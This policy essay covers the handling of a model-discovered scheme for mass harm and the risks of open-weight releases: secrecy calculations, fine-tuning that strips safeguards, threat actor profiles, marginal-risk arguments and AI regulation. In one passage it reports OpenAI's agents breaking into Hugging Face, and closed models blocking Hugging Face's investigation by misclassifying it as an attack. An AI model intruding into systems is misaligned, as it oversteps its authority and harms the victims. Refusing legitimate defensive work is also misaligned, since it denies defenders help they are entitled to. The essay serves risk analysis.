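Secrecy helps most when a defence exists or is on its way, when other people are unlikely to find the scheme soon, and when few people need to know about it. If *r* is the chance each month that someone who would misuse or spread the scheme discovers it independently, and a defence will take *t* months, the chance of such a discovery before the defence is ready is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*. For illustration, if *r* is 5 per cent, that chance is 14 per cent when the defence takes three months and 95 per cent when it takes five years. If *r* is 0.1 per cent, the chance over five years is only 6 per cent.

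A developer can learn something about *r* from how the scheme was found. If an ordinary user came across it in one evening with a public model, others probably will too. If experts needed three months with an unreleased model, the secret should last longer, at least until similar models become common. The developer could also give older models the same starting point on isolated machines and see how often they reach the scheme. This test would create additional dangerous records, so the developer should run it only if the result could change its plan.

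### When no repair exists

If nothing can yet block a scheme and anyone could carry it out, every option is poor. Sandberg doubts that bans can hold back cheap, deadly technologies forever. He favours differential technology development, or speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A developer would then keep the scheme secret to gain time to build a defence, even if the first one is years away.

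The developer should first stop its own model from helping with the scheme. If milder restrictions would fail or give the scheme away, it should withdraw the model. It should then look for a partial defence. A scheme might depend on one common product that a manufacturer could reformulate, or on goods that a government could add to a long list of those it monitors. Better ventilation, faster detection of unusual illnesses and larger stocks of general treatments might reduce deaths, and a government can fund all of these without revealing which scheme prompted the spending.

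Most of these defences need a government, but telling a government about the scheme is itself risky. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that fission could produce an enormously powerful explosion. Bostrom and colleagues recount that he first vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. A developer should approach officials responsible for public health or civil defence, not weapons, and tell them only what they need to know to prepare, though it can't be sure that the information will stay with them.

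Other developers' models may also reveal the scheme. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that developers need a process for disclosing significant risks and mitigations to one another. If a scheme has no fix, they could let a trusted government laboratory hold a test for it, run the test on each company's model and report only whether the model helped. Fewer people would then learn the scheme, but a company whose model failed might have to restrict it without knowing exactly why.

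Publishing the scheme to speed up a defence would usually be a mistake, but not always. Suppose secrecy keeps *r*, the monthly chance that someone dangerous finds the scheme, at 0.1 per cent, and a defence takes five years. If even a vague public warning raised *r* to 2 per cent and brought the defence forward by only one year, the chance that someone dangerous found the scheme before the defence was ready would rise from 6 to 62 per cent. If *r* was already 5 per cent, and a warning raised it to 6 per cent but brought the defence forward by three years, that chance would fall from 95 to 77 per cent. The warning is worthwhile in the second case because the scheme was unlikely to stay secret and the warning would greatly speed up the defence. These figures are invented, and a developer would have trouble estimating the real ones.

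A developer that stays silent still has to account for its conduct later. It could use the method behind Anthropic's public list of software flaws. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can work back from the hash to the details, but once Anthropic releases them, anyone can check that they match. A developer could publish a hash of its record of a scheme, adding a long random number to the record first so that nobody could test guesses about its contents. A single unexplained hash would attract attention, so the developer should publish hashes routinely for all its safety findings. One more entry would hardly stand out in a list as long as Anthropic's, which has 7,349.

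The developer should decide in advance which events would end the secrecy, such as a second independent discovery, an online discussion that comes close to the method, or an attempted attack. It should also have a warning ready that explains how to recognise the harm, what to avoid and how doctors can treat victims, without describing how to cause the harm. Doctors and emergency services should get the warning first, since they may have only a few hours to prepare.

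## Open-weight models and rival developers

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can tighten a classifier, close an account, read suspicious conversations or switch the model off. If it publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training, it loses all these options because other people can then run their own copies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that nobody can withdraw every copy or make sure that each one gets a safety update. The copies keep the refusals that the model learned, but anyone who has a copy can remove those refusals with further training.

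A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it has to finish its tests first. It also has to test the model that an attacker could make from the weights, not just the model it plans to publish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment must cover the harm a model could do after someone has deliberately trained it for misuse.

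The tests should include search tools, because a model can look up what it never learned. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model that knew nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data therefore protects less than it seems to. It protects even less against a scheme nobody has listed, because nobody knows which material to leave out.

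An open model also becomes more useful over time, as people build better tools for it and combine it with other models. The developer should therefore release the weights only if the model falls well short of the threshold even after training meant to make it dangerous.

Few developers test this way. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation approaches suited to open-weight models and looks for them in 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. The researchers set this standard themselves, and most of the developers released their models before it existed, but the result still suggests that most open releases rely on tests designed for closed models.

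### How well the safeguards hold

A RAND team led by Steph Guerra found that safeguards on open-weight models were cheap and easy to remove, and that these models were about as capable as frontier models. Guerra concludes that many capable actors could get a strong model that no longer refuses harmful requests. She is unsure whether anyone will ever build safeguards that survive tampering.

Some open models refuse fewer requests to begin with. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, tested GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it. The model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models CAISI compared it with, and its safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits.

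*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting open weights misses the real weakness. Further training can also strip the safeguards from closed models if the developer lets customers retrain them, as most commercial developers do. Closed developers therefore have good reason to check what their customers upload. But the two kinds of release aren't equally risky, because a closed developer can inspect the training data, refuse a job or stop offering the service.

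### Describing the attackers in advance

Whether a model is safe to publish depends partly on who might misuse it. A test that gives the model five attempts at a problem is a poor guide to what someone could achieve with a hundred. If, for example, each attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 10 per cent with five attempts and 87 per cent with a hundred.

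Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe the attackers they have in mind before they run any tests. (This is James Zhang, who was not the lead researcher on the computer-based biology study.) A profile has six attributes, each with several levels. For a cheap destructive scheme, an invented profile might look like this:

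| Attribute | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Can download and retrain an open model by following a guide |
| Prior domain knowledge | One science degree, no laboratory experience |
| Organizational capacity | Three friends who trust one another |
| Operational infrastructure | A rented garage and two good computers |
| Financial capacity | $20,000 |
| Time horizon | Six months |

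The developer can then choose testers, tools and a budget to match. Zhang compares this to medical trials, in which researchers write down their planned analysis in advance so they can't choose a flattering one later.

Existing safety frameworks are much vaguer. Among the twelve that Zhang surveyed, the AI company Magic's gives one of the most detailed descriptions of an attacker, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining either term. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe their attackers at all. Large open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, which can do the least after release, have mostly published nothing on the subject.

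Profiles of potential attackers are useful for testing against unlisted schemes because they describe people instead of methods. A developer can give three testers $20,000, a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and a harmless problem to solve, without knowing what three friends with the same budget might discover.

A developer could choose a weak attacker profile and pass easily, so outsiders should have a say in which profiles it must test. An open model will be available to attackers of every kind for years, so the developer needs to test several profiles, including one with a long time horizon. Profiles don't determine how much risk is acceptable, a question Zhang leaves for later work. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that present tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This limitation matters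 most for open models because their release can't be undone.

### What open models are good for

Open models let people run AI without depending on a company that might raise its prices, change the model or cut them off. Researchers can study open models closely and find flaws that the developer missed. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that they give startups, teachers and governments tools they couldn't otherwise get.

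Open models can also help defenders directly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used open models instead. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Some of them profit from open models, but the Hugging Face case shows that their argument about defence rests on more than self-interest.

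That argument is strongest for software, but even there defenders have to deal with every flaw, while attackers need only one that works. It is weaker for physical schemes because defences against them take much longer to build.

A developer has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out. It could run a new model as a monitored service for six months and publish the weights only if that period and a fresh open-ended search turned up nothing serious. It could publish a smaller model straight away. Researchers would get the strongest model later than they would like, but the developer could still act on early warnings.

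### How much time one developer's restraint buys

A developer's restrictions on a model protect the public only until someone else offers similar abilities with weaker safeguards. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

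Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would turn four months into nearly eight. None of these estimates measures the ability to find a cheap destructive scheme, so a developer should plan for about four months and not count on more. It will have less time if another closed developer releases a similar model with weak safeguards first.

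Four months is enough for some defences. RAND (2026) published a biosecurity strategy in August with nine measures, meant to work in layers because an attacker could get round any one of them. They fall into four groups. The timings in this table are rough guesses and not RAND's:

| Group of measures | Possible in four months | Takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and AI tools (three measures) | Checks on who uses the strongest closed models | Safeguards for open models that survive tampering |
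| Screen customers and orders for materials (one measure) | Software updates at sellers who want to cooperate | A legal duty on every seller in every major country |
| Deter attacks through early warning, tracing attackers and rapid response (three measures) | Drills, a named official in charge, orders for general medical supplies | A national network to detect new diseases |
| Detect misuse and share warnings (two measures) | A secure channel between a few companies | A system that companies and governments all use |

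Even the middle column may be optimistic. Microsoft's researchers and their partners worked on the gap in DNA screening for ten months before publishing, and an open model of similar ability could have been released halfway through that period.

Both software makers and attackers can move faster. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, a later open model from Z.ai, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A head start for defenders therefore has to be long enough for fixes to reach users' machines.

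Monitoring works only for models that run on a company's own computers, so it will miss an attacker with a private copy of an open model. Screening orders for listed materials will miss a scheme that uses unlisted ones. If the developer fears something nobody has described, general measures such as faster detection of unusual illnesses would be a better use of its time. RAND's plan covers only biology, and the host of a RAND (2026) podcast about it says it focuses on events at least ten times the scale of the Covid-19 pandemic. The plan would do little about an attack on a water system.

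Nobody will use the time unless they know it has begun. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says that developers need information about biological threats from the government, and that government departments need access to advanced commercial models. A developer that restricts a model because the model's research ability has jumped should tell the responsible officials the same week, even if it can't name a threat. The officials could at least bring forward work they had already planned.

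Starting before any such jump would be better still. Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that most dangerous thresholds in biology "have not yet been crossed". But some of the measures restrict data that scientists now share freely, which could slow medical research. Guerra would give legitimate scientists tiered access to the riskiest data and leave the rest open.

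### "Others already offer it"

A developer that wants to release a model can point out that the same help is available elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* records broad agreement on judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that from existing technology. This standard is sensible when equally strong weights are already public, because withholding another model would deprive users of its benefits and protect almost nobody.

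The trouble starts when several developers use the argument at once. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe depends on who publishes the weights. These figures are invented:

| Who publishes | Yearly chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 per cent |
| One of them | 1.0 per cent |
| Both | 1.1 per cent |

Each developer expects the other to publish, so each can truthfully claim that its own release adds only a tenth of a percentage point. Both publish, and the chance rises by a full percentage point. Both figures are correct, but together they account for only a fifth of the increase. The following year, the developers can treat 1.1 per cent as the starting point and do the same with stronger models. Comparing every release with a baseline from a fixed date, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in some of their thresholds, prevents developers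 from resetting the starting point in this way.

The claim that others will publish anyway also leaves out when. If the first developer holds back for good and the second publishes four months later, the first avoids about 0.37 percentage points of risk in the first year, because it prevents the large increase for a third of the year and the small one for the rest. That is nearly four times the figure the developer would use to justify a release. Whether holding back is worth the lost benefits depends partly on whether anyone uses the four months to prepare.

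The developer also has to compare its open model with other open models. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on a test of practical biology, according to Zhang. Rival open models scored about the same. They support a marginal-risk argument much more than the closed model does, because their weights were already public, while OpenAI could still filter the closed model's answers and ban users.

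### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The same reasoning can apply to a whole company. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

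Anthropic's main reason is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful developer also loses the chance to study the strongest models and influence how others use them. Anthropic adds that no company can build some of the strongest protections alone. It had hoped its commitments would encourage governments to make binding rules, but these came more slowly than it expected. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

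Critics such as Nathan Calvin see this as breaking a promise that other people had relied on. A pledge to pause matters most when competition is fierce, because a company with a comfortable lead can easily wait anyway. If the pledge lapses whenever a rival is close, it won't apply when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. A company can also nearly always find a rival that seems close.

Anthropic's argument is fairly convincing for training but less so for release. With open models four months behind, a developer that stopped training for a year would probably fall behind them and have little effect on which models people used. If it instead kept training and withheld a finished model, it would lose revenue but keep its understanding of the technology. Anthropic did this with its Mythos-class models in 2026, after it had dropped the promise. So a company can show restraint without a promise,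 but outsiders can't count on it, and neither can a rival that would slow down if it knew the others would too.

### Laws, an accord and calls to slow down

Rules that cover every developer would remove much of the case against restraint. By December 2026 several measures existed, but few of them could stop a release:

| Measure | Who can enforce it | Strongest consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
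| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Commission | An order to restrict or withdraw the model, or a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | A fine of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | A fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
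| White House accord | Nobody | Embarrassment | Six companies signed on 29 September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei's call to pace development | Nobody | Embarrassment | Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company |

The EU has the strongest powers. The AI Act exempts developers of open models from some duties, unless a model poses systemic risk. They must then assess and reduce that risk like any other developer. An order to withdraw an open model would not affect copies people had already downloaded, so the Commission would have to act before publication.

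The law may also miss some open models because its presumption of systemic risk applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2, two of the strongest open models at the start of 2026. Both fall below the threshold, though the Commission can designate a model below it if it finds the model capable enough. California's threshold is ten times higher. Developers of efficient open models could therefore approach the frontier without automatically triggering either law.

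The two state laws mainly require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. A company whose framework allows it to publish the weights of a dangerous model could do so without breaking its own rules.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it in September 2026 as an agreement to "self-police". An auditor could expose a company that ignored its own policy. But the signatories can leave at any time, and the Chinese companies that develop the leading open models didn't sign.

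*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The first step is the easiest of the three because a company can admit an evaluator without falling behind a competitor. Evaluators could also make it easier to coordinate on speed. In the example with two developers, both might hold back if each could verify that the other was doing so.

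China's role is harder to predict. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and within a day the model had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The following day, President Xi Jinping encouraged open-source development and, in the same speech, called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI secure. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) reports that American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models by August. Such restrictions could discourage US companies from using Kimi K3, but they would have little effect on an attacker who already has a copy.

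*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the risks of open-weight models an "area of mutual interest", because the models cross borders and no single developer can control them. A cheap method of mass harm found with a Chinese model could kill people in Shanghai as easily as in Chicago. Governments that won't agree to a pause might still agree that developers should test how a model behaves after hostile training before they publish its weights. That would delay each release by weeks and wouldn't require any developer to fall behind its rivals.
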